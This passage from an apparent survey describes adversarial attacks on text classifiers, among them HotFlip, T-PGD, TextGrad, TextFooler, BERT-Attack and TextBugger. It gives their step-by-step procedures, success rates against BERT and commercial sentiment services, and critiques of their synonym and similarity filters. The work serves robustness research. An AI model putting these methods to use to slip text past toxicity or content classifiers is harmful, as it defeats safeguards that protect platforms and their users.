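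Many attacks therefore use the gradient to shortlist changes and then compute the exact loss for each one. *White-to-Black* (Gil, Chai and colleagues, 2019) tested HotFlip+, a variant of HotFlip that does this, on a classifier of toxic comments. The numbers are averages per comment.

| Method | Character flips needed |
|---|---|
| Random flips | 56.0 |
| HotFlip, greedy | 13.8 |
| HotFlip, beam width 10 | 4.5 |
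| HotFlip+, beam width 3 | 3.2 |

HotFlip+ took almost three times as long per comment as HotFlip with a beam of 10. Even greedy HotFlip needed only a quarter as many flips as random choice, so the rough gradient estimate is very informative. The wider beam helped almost entirely on the roughly 15% of comments that mostly repeat profanities. On the others, greedy search needed 2.24 flips and the beam of 10 needed 2.16.

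A shortlist can still miss good changes if it covers too few positions. The version of HotFlip commonly used to attack retrieval models picks one position at random at each step and checks the 150 most promising tokens there. Su and colleagues instead checked the top five tokens at each of 30 positions, which took the same number of passes and raised the success rate against one retrieval model by 15% and 17% on two sets of questions.

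### Taking small steps: T-PGD

Projected gradient descent, a standard image attack, handles a curved loss by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each. Whenever the total change exceeds a limit, it moves the altered image back to the nearest permitted point (the "projection"). Yuan, Zhang and colleagues adapted the method to text as T-PGD in *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!* (2023). After each step, T-PGD turns the shifted embeddings back into text with the output layer of a masked language model, a model trained to fill in blanks.

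1. Hide one random word of the text behind a blank, look up the embeddings and add a little random noise.
2. Pass them through the first layers of a BERT model and let the output layer turn the result into words.
3. If the resulting text is new and closer to the original than any earlier attempt, submit it to the target model.
4. If the attack has not succeeded, compute the gradient, move the embeddings a small step to raise the loss, project them back if necessary, and return to step 2.

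Step 4 continues from the shifted embeddings even if the decoded text has not changed, so steps too small to change a word on their own can add up to a change. A single first-order jump would select the word closest to the initial direction, but small steps can change direction as the gradient changes and reach a different word.

T-PGD takes its gradients from the attacker's own BERT model and sees only the labels the target returns. Against a BERT target, its success rate was still 97.0% on SST-2, 94.0% on MNLI and 94.5% on AG News. TextFooler, which sees confidence scores, reached 85.4%, 72.3% and 88.7%. When Yuan and colleagues replaced the gradient steps with random noise of the same mean and variance, success on SST-2 fell to 47.5%, and average similarity to the original fell from 0.92 to 0.79. The gradient matters, but rewriting sentences through a language model with random noise still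 misled the classifier almost half the time on SST-2.

T-PGD averaged 211 queries per sentence against XLNet, another pretrained model. This was about twice as many as TextFooler, though T-PGD changed fewer words (15% compared with 20%). Capping the number of steps at 500 reduced the average to 90 queries and lowered the success rate from 97% to 89%.

Its loss includes a second term that rewards reconstructing the original sentence. Without that term, the attack succeeded on every SST-2 sentence against BERT, and the similarity again dropped to 0.79. Even with it, three human judges agreed with the original label on only 68% of the altered texts, compared with 92% of the unaltered ones. Some of the successful attacks therefore changed the sentence's actual sentiment.

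### Choosing positions and tokens together: TextGrad

T-PGD changes all the embeddings at once and does not directly control how many words change. *TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) sets an explicit limit on that number. A masked language model first proposes candidates for each position. TextGrad then optimises two sets of variables. The variable z_i is 1 if the attack changes position i and 0 otherwise, and u_ij is 1 if it uses candidate j there. The z_i must sum to at most k, the limit on changed words, and the u_ij for each position must sum to 1.

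Gradient steps cannot update a variable that must be either 0 or 1, so TextGrad lets each variable take any value between 0 and 1 and treats it as a probability. At each step, it uses these probabilities to draw 20 random versions of the altered text, so the network processes only real tokens, not mixtures of them. It then averages the gradients from the 20 versions, adjusts the probabilities and projects them back within the limits.

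The attack's loss is the gap between the original label's raw score and the highest score of any other label, and it becomes zero once another label scores higher. After that, only a second term that favours fluent text is active. After 20 steps, TextGrad samples 20 finished texts and keeps the most fluent one that misleads the model. If none does, TextGrad starts again, up to ten times.

Hou and colleagues compared it with HotFlip and with a greedy search that ranks words and tests candidates by querying the model. All three used the same method of generating candidates and could change up to a quarter of the words. These are the success rates on SST-2:

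| Attack | BERT | RoBERTa | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 56.1% | 23.3% | 18.4% |
| Greedy search with queries | 87.8% | 91.1% | 88.5% |
| TextGrad | 93.5% | 96.5% | 93.5% |

The first two rows show that trying the candidates worked far better than relying on a single first-order estimate, and against RoBERTa it succeeded almost four times as often. TextGrad's lead over the greedy search is much smaller, but it grows when fewer words can be changed. Against BERT, with a limit of 5% of the words, TextGrad succeeded on 31.6% of sentences and the greedy search on 18.0%. Much of TextGrad's strength comes from restarts and sampling. Without either, its success rate against BERT fell to 78.3%, below that of the greedy search.

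TextGrad took 3.65 seconds per text on SST-2, compared with 1.03 for TextFooler and 11.44 for GBDA. GBDA also optimises probabilities, but over the whole vocabulary. TextGrad's altered texts are often invalid. In a sample of 100 successful attacks, four annotators gave them the original label 43.5% of the time on average.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran TextGrad on AG News, where it succeeded on 86% of texts against BERT and 79% against RoBERTa. TextFooler reached 79% and 84%, so using gradients was an advantage only against BERT. Their own attack, Charmer, uses no gradients. It inserts a space at each position in turn to find the sensitive positions, then tries every character at those positions and keeps the most damaging one. Charmer succeeded on 98.5% of texts against BERT and 96.9% against RoBERTa, with fewer than four character edits on average, while TextGrad's word replacements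 against BERT amounted to about 55 character edits.

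## Replacing words with synonyms: TextFooler and its relatives

Once TextFooler has ranked the words of a text by the effect of deleting each one, it has to find substitutes that change the prediction but keep the meaning. Researchers still use TextFooler as a benchmark. *destroR* (2025) lists it as a standard baseline, and *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a new detector of altered texts against it.

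### From ranked words to an altered text

The procedure that Jin and colleagues describe runs as follows:

1. Drop the stop words and take the highest-ranked word that remains.
2. Collect up to 50 candidates, the words whose embeddings are closest to the word's own. Their cosine similarity to it must exceed 0.7.
3. Keep only the candidates with the same part of speech.
4. Put each remaining candidate into the text and discard it if the sentence similarity does not exceed the threshold ε. Query the target model with the others.
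5. If any candidate produces a wrong label, choose the one that leaves the text most similar to the original, and stop.
6. Otherwise, keep the candidate that lowers the correct label's score most, if any of them lowers it, and move on to the next word.

The attack fails if it reaches the end of the list without a wrong label.

Jin and colleagues give the example of a negative review from MR: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." TextFooler misled an LSTM by changing "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully". The reconstruction below uses those three real replacements, but the scores, the order of the words and the rejected candidates are invented.

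Ranking the 12 words takes 13 queries. "The", "in", "are" and "from" are stop words, which leaves eight words. Suppose the negative label starts with a score of 0.95, ε is 0.84, and "contrived", "totally" and "situations" rank highest.

| Word | Candidate | Same part of speech? | Sentence similarity | Negative score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| contrived | contrivance | no | – | – | discarded |
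| contrived | manufactured | yes | 0.80 | – | discarded |
| contrived | fabricated | yes | 0.92 | 0.84 | passed over |
| contrived | engineered | yes | 0.91 | 0.76 | kept |
| totally | wholly | yes | 0.97 | 0.70 | passed over |
| totally | fully | yes | 0.96 | 0.58 | kept |
| situations | scenarios | yes | 0.88 | 0.35 | wrong label, less similar |
| situations | circumstances | yes | 0.93 | 0.44 | wrong label, chosen |

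For the first two words, no candidate changes the label, so the attack keeps whichever lowers the negative score the most. For the third word, two candidates change the label. "Scenarios" lowers the negative score further, but the attack now chooses by similarity, so it picks "circumstances".

### Embeddings that push antonyms apart

Ordinary embeddings would be a poor source of synonyms because they place words that occur in similar contexts close together, and opposites often occur in similar contexts. Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, found "cheaper" and "inexpensive" among the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" in GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings.

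Their method, counter-fitting, adjusts finished embeddings with the help of lists of synonyms and antonyms. It measures the distance between two words as d = 1 − cos, where cos is the cosine similarity of their embeddings, and minimises the sum of three costs:

Antonym cost = Σ max(0, 1 − d_new), over all antonym pairs

Synonym cost = Σ d_new, over all synonym pairs

Preservation cost = Σ max(0, d_new − d_old), over all pairs that were close neighbours at the start

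If "cheap" and "expensive" start with a cosine similarity of 0.7, their distance is 0.3 and the pair adds 0.7 to the antonym penalty. The pair's penalty reaches zero when the two embeddings are at right angles, and pushing them further apart doesn't reduce it any more. The synonym penalty pulls synonyms together. The preservation penalty keeps words that were originally close from drifting apart, so that the embeddings retain the information learned from large amounts of text.

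Mrkšić and colleagues used 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs, and the adjustment took less than two minutes on a laptop. Afterwards, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". TextFooler also needs a part-of-speech filter because neighbours can include words like "afford", which is a verb. On SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people rated for similarity, the rank correlation between GloVe and the human ratings rose from 0.41 to 0.58. For embeddings already trained on paraphrases, it rose from 0.69 to 0.74, close to the 0.78 that an individual annotator reaches on average.

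Counter-fitting handles antonyms very well but not words with several meanings, because each word has the same embedding in every sentence. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) tested how well the similarity of counter-fitted embeddings separates synonyms that fit the sentence from other words. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. The score was 0.98 for antonyms but only 0.63 for synonyms of a different sense of the word. For other forms of the same word, such as "recommends" for "recommend", it was 0.43, so raising the similarity threshold favours changes of tense or number over real synonyms.

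In a news item about a private rocket launch, the 30 nearest neighbours of "team" included "squad" and "group" but also "appliance", "computer" and "chore". All five are nouns, so the part-of-speech filter keeps them, and the sentence similarity check has to remove the ones that don't fit.

### The sentence similarity check

TextFooler uses the Universal Sentence Encoder to compare the text before and after each replacement. TextAttack, which reimplements TextFooler from its released code, compares only the 15 words around the replacement. It skips the check for shorter texts, such as the 12-word review above.

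It also compares each new version with the previous one, not with the original. Jin and colleagues' pseudocode does the same, although their description mentions the original text. Small losses of similarity can therefore add up. The threshold allows an angle of 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees, or a cosine of 0.88) between the two versions' vectors. In the worst case, three replacements within the same 15 words could turn the vector by 86 degrees, leaving almost no similarity to the original.

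The threshold is partly the result of a bug. TextAttack's developers found that the released code does not divide the angle by π when converting it into a similarity. With the division, the intended minimum of 0.5 would have accepted vectors at right angles, so the bug made the check much stricter.

Even so, the sentence encoder is poor at detecting changes in the meaning of individual words. Chiang and Lee took news items that TextFooler had attacked and replaced up to ten of the same words with synonyms, antonyms, random common words or other known types of substitute. Antonyms left the sentence about as similar to the original as synonyms did, and even random common words kept the similarity at roughly 0.8 or more. Two texts that share most of their words get similar vectors almost regardless of what the remaining words mean. A strict similarity threshold therefore mainly limits how much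 the attack can change, and antonyms would again be a problem if the source of candidate words did not exclude them.

### Results against BERT

Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 test texts per dataset. The table gives their results against BERT, including those on a dataset of real and fake news articles that average 885 words.

| Dataset | Original accuracy | After-attack accuracy | Words changed | Queries per text |
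|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| IMDB | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| AG News | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Fake news | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
| SNLI | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |
| MNLI (matched) | 85.1% | 9.6% | 15.2% | 78 |

BERT was harder to attack than the older networks. On IMDB, a convolutional network's accuracy fell from 89.2% to 0.0% with 3.5% of the words changed. The share of words changed varied between tasks. An average IMDB review needed about 13 replacements in 215 words, while a news item needed more than nine in 43, perhaps because names and technical terms throughout the item point to its topic. Accuracy held up best on fake news detection because the attack easily made real articles look fake but rarely made fake ones look real.

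Removing the sentence similarity check made the attack stronger and cheaper. These are the figures with and without it:

| Dataset | After-attack accuracy | Words changed | Queries | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 11.5% → 6.2% | 16.7% → 14.8% | 166 → 131 | 0.65 → 0.58 |
| IMDB | 13.6% → 11.2% | 6.1% → 4.0% | 1,134 → 884 | 0.86 → 0.82 |
| SNLI | 4.0% → 3.6% | 18.5% → 18.3% | 60 → 57 | 0.45 → 0.44 |
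| MNLI (matched) | 9.6% → 7.9% | 15.2% → 14.5% | 78 → 70 | 0.57 → 0.56 |

The similarity check makes little difference on SNLI. Jin and colleagues attribute the small change in similarity to the encoder, which they consider less sensitive on short sentences. If their experiments also skipped the check for texts under 15 words, as TextAttack does, a simpler explanation is that it rarely ran, because SNLI sentences average eight words.

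In their examples, "place" in "like a south of the border melrose place" became "spot" with the check and "mise" without it. In a sentence about animated faces, "expressive" became "affective" with the check and "diction" without it. The check removed the worst choices, but few readers would accept "affective" as a synonym for "expressive". When *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) tightened the similarity thresholds and added a grammar checker, TextFooler's success rate dropped by at least 71 percentage points on each of three review datasets.

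### Where the replacements go wrong

Jin and colleagues list three kinds of error. The first is choosing a synonym for the wrong sense of a word, as when "One man shows the ransom money to the other" became "One man testify the ransom money to the other". "Show" and "testify" can both mean to give evidence that something happened, but "testify" can't mean to display an object.

The second is broken grammar, as when "A man with headphones is biking" became "A man with headphones is motorcycle". Jin and colleagues point out that "biking" can be a noun or a verb. Another reason is that the filter lets nouns and verbs replace each other, according to Chiang and Lee's summary of the attack's constraints.

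The third error is that a replacement can change the correct label. Suppose the first sentence of a pair is "a kid with red hat is running" and the second, which follows from it, is "a kid is running". If the attack changes "kid" to "girl" in the second sentence, it no longer follows, because the child could be a boy. A classifier that switches from "entailment" to "neutral" is right, yet this counts as a successful attack. In a film review, the same replacement would almost never affect the sentiment. The low after-attack accuracy on SNLI therefore probably exaggerates the classifier's weakness more than the figures for reviews do.

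### Letting a language model propose the words

Counter-fitted embeddings give a word the same neighbours in every sentence. A masked language model such as BERT, which is trained to fill in blanks, can take the rest of the sentence into account. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) illustrates the difference with "The restaurant service was poor". An embedding neighbour of "poor" is "broke", which fits a person without money but not a restaurant's service. A masked language model can use the context to produce "terrible" instead.

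BAE replaces the chosen word with a blank and uses BERT to find the 50 most likely words to fill it. It then filters these candidates by part of speech and a sentence similarity threshold of 0.8, and chooses among the rest much as TextFooler does. BAE can also insert a new word next to an important one, again using BERT to fill a blank.

The candidates usually fit the grammar, but the model has no access to the original word and can therefore suggest its opposite. In "the food was good", "bad" fits as well as "good". BAE's two filters do little to prevent such swaps, because both words are adjectives and the Universal Sentence Encoder barely separates antonyms from synonyms.

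In one of Garg and Ramakrishnan's human evaluations, annotators rated BAE's replacements 3.91 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 3.17 for TextFooler's and 4.26 for the original texts. But BAE's replacements alone were less effective against BERT on MR, reducing its accuracy to 44.1%, while TextFooler reduced it to 30.7%. Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest that words proposed by BERT may have little effect on a classifier built from the same BERT. Allowing BAE to either replace or insert at each position reduced accuracy to 20.3%, and doing both reduced it to 19.2%. However, insertions can produce clumsy text, such as "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises".

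*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) gives BERT the whole sentence, with the original word left in place, and takes the most likely tokens at each position as candidates. If "cat" is masked in "I like the cat", the remaining words don't indicate whether the missing word was "cat" or "dog". When "cat" is left in, BERT's other suggestions tend to be closer to it in meaning. This method also takes less computation than BAE, because one run of BERT gives candidates for every position, while BAE needs a new run for each word it attacks.

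BERT-Attack's substitutes can still include antonyms. It uses a dictionary to remove them for sentiment tasks, but not for other tasks. This may be harmless in topic classification, since a report of falling share prices is business news just like a report of rising ones. In entailment, an antonym can reverse the correct answer. Li, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that some candidates are antonyms or unrelated words. Their published examples include a review in which "i highly recommend it" becomes "i inordinately recommend it", which turns strong praise into something close to admitting that the praise is excessive.

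BERT splits rare words into several tokens, and a prediction for one piece is not a replacement for the word. BERT-Attack handles these words in three steps:

1. Take the K most likely tokens for each of the word's t pieces and form all K^t combinations.
2. Join each combination into a word and compute its perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the language model finds it.
3. Keep the K combinations with the lowest perplexity as candidates.

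Chiang and Lee give K as 48, so a word split into two pieces has 2,304 combinations and a word split into three has 110,592. The attacker processes these combinations with its own BERT, without querying the target. When Li, Ma and colleagues skipped split words, the attack became less effective, and after-attack accuracy rose from 5.1% to 7.1% on Yelp and from 11.9% to 14.7% on MNLI.

They compared BERT-Attack with TextFooler against the same kind of BERT classifier. In each cell, TextFooler comes first.

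| Dataset | After-attack accuracy | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 13.6% / 11.4% | 6.1% / 4.4% | 1,134 / 454 |
| AG News | 12.5% / 10.6% | 22.0% / 15.4% | 357 / 213 |
| Fake news | 19.3% / 15.5% | 11.7% / 1.1% | 4,403 / 1,558 |
| SNLI, second sentence | 4.0% / 7.4% | 18.5% / 12.4% | 60 / 16 |

BERT-Attack did better than TextFooler except on the very short SNLI sentences, which give the model little context. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from better candidates, because BERT-Attack also applies no part-of-speech filter, and Chiang and Lee list its highest similarity threshold as 0.7, well below TextFooler's 0.88. The same attack can also give very different results under different settings. TextFooler left BERT with 30.7% accuracy on MR in Garg and Ramakrishnan's experiments but 11.5% in Jin and colleagues' experiments.

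In a third approach, *A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) gives BERT the original sentence followed by a copy with the word blanked out. It then discards candidates that are too far from the original word in the counter-fitted embeddings, which addresses the antonym problem directly. In "This film is a portrait of grace in this world", TextFooler replaced "portrait" with "spitting", presumably because of the phrase "spitting image", while this attack chose "sketch". Against BERT on IMDB, the attack reduced accuracy to 9.5% with 4.2% of the words changed. On SNLI, it increased the number of grammatical errors by 1.9%, compared with 9.7% for TextFooler. A drawback is that the attack has to run BERT separately for each word.

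Chiang and Lee took the words that TextFooler had replaced in AG News and sorted the top 30 candidates from three of these sources into types. The figures are averages per word.

| Type of candidate | Counter-fitted embeddings | BERT, word hidden | BERT, word visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym in the right sense | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Synonym in another sense | 1.01 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Antonym | 0 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
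| Other form of the same word | 1.55 | 0.57 | 1.19 |
| Anything else | 27.22 | 28.93 | 27.99 |

BERT proposes more synonyms when it can see the original word, but the embeddings still supply more, and they supply no antonyms. The last row overstates the problem somewhat, because it includes good substitutes that WordNet doesn't list as synonyms. Even so, many of the candidates are unusable. For "team" in the rocket story, BERT with the word hidden proposed "google", "helicopter" and "charity", which fit a sentence about setting a launch date but don't mean "team".

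A more recent attack on models that process images and text, *HQA-VLAttack* (2026), returns to counter-fitted embeddings for substitutes. It uses BERT-Attack's candidates only for words that the embeddings do not cover.

### WordNet and HowNet

Attackers can also take synonyms from a hand-compiled dictionary. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) still uses WordNet, as PWWS does, and tries the most similar synonym first. WordNet groups synonyms by sense, so in principle it could help avoid the errors that come from using embeddings. In "I highly recommend it", "recommend" means to express a good opinion, and the synonym for that sense is "commend". "Urge" and "advocate" belong to another sense, as in recommending that people stay at home.

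PWWS ignores this information and pools the synonyms of all senses. Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 words that it had replaced in AG News and found that only 20.2% of the substitutes matched the sense in the sentence, while 75.4% belonged to a different sense. In a report on the poisoning of the Ukrainian politician Viktor Yushchenko, for example, PWWS changed "blood" to "lineage", so the scientist who had analysed his blood "analyzed his lineage". The percentages are approximate because a program chose the intended sense of each word, and such programs make mistakes, but the gap is too wide for those mistakes to explain. Attackers could avoid much of this problem by looking up the sense first, though they would have even fewer candidates left.

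WordNet also lacks synonyms for many words. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) instead uses HowNet, which describes more than 100,000 English and Chinese words with about 2,000 basic units of meaning called sememes. The attack can replace one word with another if both are the same part of speech and a sense of one has exactly the same sememes as a sense of the other.

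This produces many more candidates, an average of 11 to 14 per word, compared with three or four from WordNet. For "pie", WordNet offered nothing, while HowNet offered more than 60 words, including "cheese", "popcorn" and "chocolate". Zang and colleagues then combined each source with the same greedy search and attacked BERT:

| Source | IMDB | SST-2 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings and a language model | 62.5% | 56.2% | 42.4% |
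| WordNet | 73.0% | 64.6% | 52.7% |
| HowNet | 80.5% | 74.8% | 66.3% |

These success rates are more informative than most comparisons between attacks because the search stays the same, but much of HowNet's lead could come from its larger number of candidates. Two words can also share sememes without being synonyms. Pie and popcorn are both food, and swapping them would not change the sentiment of a film review. In SNLI, however, the swap can change the correct label, because "a woman is eating popcorn" does not follow from "a woman is eating pie".

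In human evaluation, the complete attacks built on these three sources did not differ significantly in how often they preserved the original label. That test covered only SST-2, a sentiment dataset, where swapping one food for another doesn't change the correct label. It cannot show whether HowNet's advantage on SNLI comes from misleading the classifier or from changing the correct answer.

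## Misspelling words: TextBugger and other character changes

A synonym attack fails when a word has no acceptable synonym, or when the available ones leave the prediction unchanged. Misspellings avoid the first problem because any word can be misspelt, and readers can usually still tell which word the writer meant. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, give the example of a film review, "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness". Their classifier labelled it positive, but changing "beautiful" to "beuatiful" made the label negative.

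### What a typo does to the input

A word-level model maps nearly every typo to the same "unknown" embedding, so the choice of edit hardly matters. When Gao and colleagues attacked a word-level LSTM, they found only small differences between kinds of typo, and enlarging the model's dictionary from 5,000 to 20,000 words also made little difference.

A subword model such as BERT doesn't need an "unknown" entry for a misspelt word, because it can build the word from smaller pieces. *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "boston", which is a single token. The misspelling "bosfon" becomes three: "bo", "sf" and "on". The network then receives three embeddings that it learned largely from other words, and every later token moves two places along.

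A character-level model computes a word's representation from its letters. One wrong letter changes that representation and can move it close to that of an unrelated word. For example, HotFlip's misspelling "loral" ended up near "moral".

Pruthi and colleagues found that subword and character models were more vulnerable to misspellings than models that discard a misspelt word altogether, even though they keep most of its letters. They attacked sentiment classifiers trained on single sentences from film reviews, trying every permitted edit until one changed the label. The edits could swap, drop or insert letters inside a word, or replace a letter with a neighbour on the keyboard. They kept each word's first and last letters and did not edit stop words or words of fewer than four letters.

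| Input to the classifier | Accuracy, no attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words (LSTM) | 79.2% | 58.6% | 40.2% |
| Words and characters (LSTM) | 80.5% | 56.6% | 35.6% |
| Characters (LSTM) | 70.3% | 32.6% | 14.0% |
| Word pieces (BERT) | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |

BERT was 11 points more accurate than the word-level LSTM before the attack and 13 points less accurate after a single edit. Pruthi and colleagues explain this by the number of distinct inputs the attacker can create. Inserting one letter inside "beautiful" gives about 200 different strings. A word-level model maps nearly all of them to the same "unknown" embedding, so the attacker gets one useful attempt. BERT and character-level models can react differently to each string, and the attacker needs only one that works. The same reasoning explains why insertions hurt BERT most. They reduced its accuracy to 46.2%,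 while swaps reduced it to 64.1%, and "beautiful" allows only six swaps.

Accidental typos are a milder test. In *Adv-BERT*, Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020) simulated typing mistakes and found that hitting the wrong key harmed BERT more than inserting or deleting a letter. Typos in informative words did more damage than typos elsewhere. In *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026) added random typos to SST-2 sentences at rates of up to 40%. At the 40% rate, the number of tokens in BERT's inputs grew by 29.8%, and BERT lost 20.4% of its original accuracy. PIXEL, which processes an image of the text and so has no tokens to break up, lost only 3.5%, although it was less accurate than BERT on clean text.

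BERT and PIXEL differ in more than their input format, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of splitting words. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained fourteen language models that differed only in their tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. On questions with realistic spelling and formatting changes, the model that processed single bytes was considerably more robust than those with standard subword tokenisers. The character-level LSTM in the table did poorly, but that experiment measured robustness to deliberate attacks rather than to typical errors. A byte-level model may handle most typos well and still fail on one that an attacker finds by trying hundreds. The LSTM was also a small network trained only on film reviews.

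### DeepWordBug's random edits

After ranking the words, DeepWordBug misspells them from the top of the list down. It can turn "artist" into "artsit" by swapping two adjacent letters, "arxist" by substituting one, "artst" by deleting one or "articst" by inserting one. It chooses the position and any new letter at random. A swap counts as two edits and the other changes as one, and the attack continues until it reaches its edit limit. It never tests whether a particular misspelling lowers the confidence score, so it uses almost all its queries to rank the words.

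Most of DeepWordBug's effect comes from how it ranks the words to change. With up to 30 edits per review, it reduced a word-level LSTM's accuracy on Amazon reviews from 95.5% to 36.2%. Thirty edits is a lot for reviews that average 83 words, but misspelling 30 randomly chosen words only reduced accuracy to 93.9%. On Yelp reviews, DeepWordBug reduced a character-level convolutional network's accuracy from 95.3% to 42.8%, while edits at random positions reduced it to 91.2%.

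### TextBugger's five changes

TextBugger tests several changes to each word before choosing one. Li and colleagues call them "bugs":

| Change | Limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a space | Words shorter than six characters | weak → wea k |
| Delete a random letter | Not the first or last | foolish → folish |
| Swap two adjacent letters | Words longer than four letters; not the first or last letter | foolish → fooilsh |
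| Replace a character | A look-alike or a neighbour on the keyboard | foolish → fo0lish |
| Replace the word | One of its five nearest neighbours in GloVe embeddings | foolish → silly |

The limit on inserting spaces exists because a long word might split into two real words. Li and colleagues' list of examples includes "f oolish", which exceeds the limit because "foolish" has seven letters.

The TextBugger paper also says that GloVe neighbours are guaranteed to be similar in meaning. This is too strong, since GloVe places some opposites close together. The attack's main protection is a check that the changed sentence's similarity to the original stays above 0.8, and this check often misses swaps between opposites.

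For each word, TextBugger tries each change separately in the current text, queries the target model, and keeps the change that most lowers the confidence score for the original label. Suppose the model scores a review 0.95 for negative, and the five changes to "foolish" bring the score to 0.90, 0.72, 0.81, 0.60 and 0.88. TextBugger keeps the fourth change, "fo0lish", and moves on to the next word.

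After each replacement, TextBugger measures how similar the new text is to the original, and it stops attacking the text if the similarity has fallen to 0.8 or below. TextFooler discards only the candidate that made the text too different and tries another. TextBugger can therefore fail on a text where a search that tried more candidates would have succeeded.

### Finding the words with weights or with scores

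With access to the weights, TextBugger ranks words by the derivative of the predicted label's confidence score:

C(w_i) = ∂F_Y(X) / ∂w_i

F_Y(X) is the confidence score for label Y on text X, as before. The classifier represents each word as an embedding of 300 numbers, so the formula gives 300 derivatives per word. Li and colleagues do not say how to combine them into one score, so anyone reimplementing the attack has to choose a method. Yoo and Qi sum the absolute values, while Liu and colleagues take the Euclidean length of the gradient and average it over a word's pieces. These two methods can rank words differently, and both discard the sign of each derivative.

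With only confidence scores, TextBugger first narrows the search to the sentences that matter:

1. Split the text into sentences and submit each one on its own.
2. Drop the sentences whose label differs from that of the whole text, and sort the rest by their confidence score for that label.
3. In the first sentence, score each word by how much deleting it lowers the confidence score, and rank the words.
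4. Work down the ranking, making the most damaging of the five changes to each word.
5. Stop when the label changes or the similarity gets too low. If the sentence runs out of words, go on to the next one.

The first two steps assume that most sentences in a review describe facts and only a few carry the opinion. They can go wrong when the meaning depends on several sentences together. In "I expected a masterpiece. I was wrong", the classifier would probably label the first sentence positive on its own. TextBugger would then drop that sentence when attacking the negative review and never try changing "masterpiece".

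### Does the cost grow more slowly than the text?

Li and colleagues' abstract puts TextBugger's computational complexity as "sub-linear to the text length", meaning that doubling the text less than doubles the work. The paper offers no proof. The number of queries follows roughly from the steps above:

queries ≈ 1 + k + s·m + b·c

Here k is the number of sentences, s the number the attack has to work on, m the number of words in each, c the number of words changed, and b the number of changes tried per word. The 1 is for the original text.

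If a review has 12 sentences of 18 words each, and the attack works on two sentences and changes five words, trying five changes for each, it needs 1 + 12 + 36 + 25 = 74 queries. Ranking all 216 words in the review would raise the total to 242. A review twice as long needs only 12 more queries, or 86, if two sentences and five changed words are still enough.

Even in this favourable case, the number of sentences grows in proportion to the length of the text, so the amount of computation becomes linear for very long texts. It can't be sub-linear, because the classifier has to process every sentence at least once. Longer texts may also need more changes. Against IBM's and Microsoft's services, the number of changed words rose roughly with text length.

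The measured times fit the claim better. IMDB reviews are 6.7 times as long as MR sentences in Li and colleagues' data, and TextBugger took between 1.4 and 6.4 times as long to attack them, depending on the service. But DeepWordBug, whose queries grow in proportion to the text, also took less than 6.7 times as long on six of the ten targets. Network delays and differences between the datasets make these times a poor test of how the amount of work grows with text length. They do show that TextBugger was faster than DeepWordBug on every target, usually by a wide margin. On IMDB reviews sent to Google's service, for example, TextBugger took 33 seconds per text and DeepWordBug took 267.

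### Results on the systems of 2018

With access to the weights, TextBugger succeeded on 90.5% of IMDB reviews against a convolutional network and changed 4.2% of the words, or about nine per review. Against an LSTM, it succeeded on 86.7% and changed 6.9%. The short MR sentences were somewhat harder, with 85.1% success against the convolutional network and 9.8% of the words changed, or about three in 32. In these sentiment tests, modifying a random 10% of the words succeeded on at most 2.7% of texts.

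In one example, six changes, including "awf ul", "literaly" and "fo0lish", turned a 99.8% negative rating into an 81.0% positive one. The review began "I love these awful 80's summer camp movies", so it already contained some evidence for the positive label. Another change only capitalised "no". Li and colleagues suspect that the embeddings treat "no" and "No" as different words.

They then attacked nine online sentiment services and fastText, a ready-made classifier from Facebook, using only the scores. These are the results on IMDB:

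| Target | TextBugger: success | TextBugger: words changed | DeepWordBug: success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 100.0% | 1.2% | 68.1% |
| Microsoft | 100.0% | 5.7% | 56.3% |
| TextProcessing | 97.2% | 8.9% | 57.3% |
| IBM | 97.1% | 8.6% | 34.5% |
| TheySay | 94.3% | 4.1% | 9.5% |
| ParallelDots | 92.0% | 2.2% | 79.6% |
| Aylien | 90.0% | 1.4% | 63.8% |
| fastText | 85.4% | 5.0% | 67.0% |
| Google | 70.1% | 1.9% | 43.6% |
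| Mashape | 65.7% | 6.1% | 31.1% |

DeepWordBug changed 10% of the words in every case, so TextBugger did better with fewer changes. The most likely reason is that TextBugger tests the changes before choosing one, though being able to replace whole words also helped. On MR, TextBugger's success rate ranged from 65.5% against fastText to 98.8% against IBM, and was 86.9% against Google.

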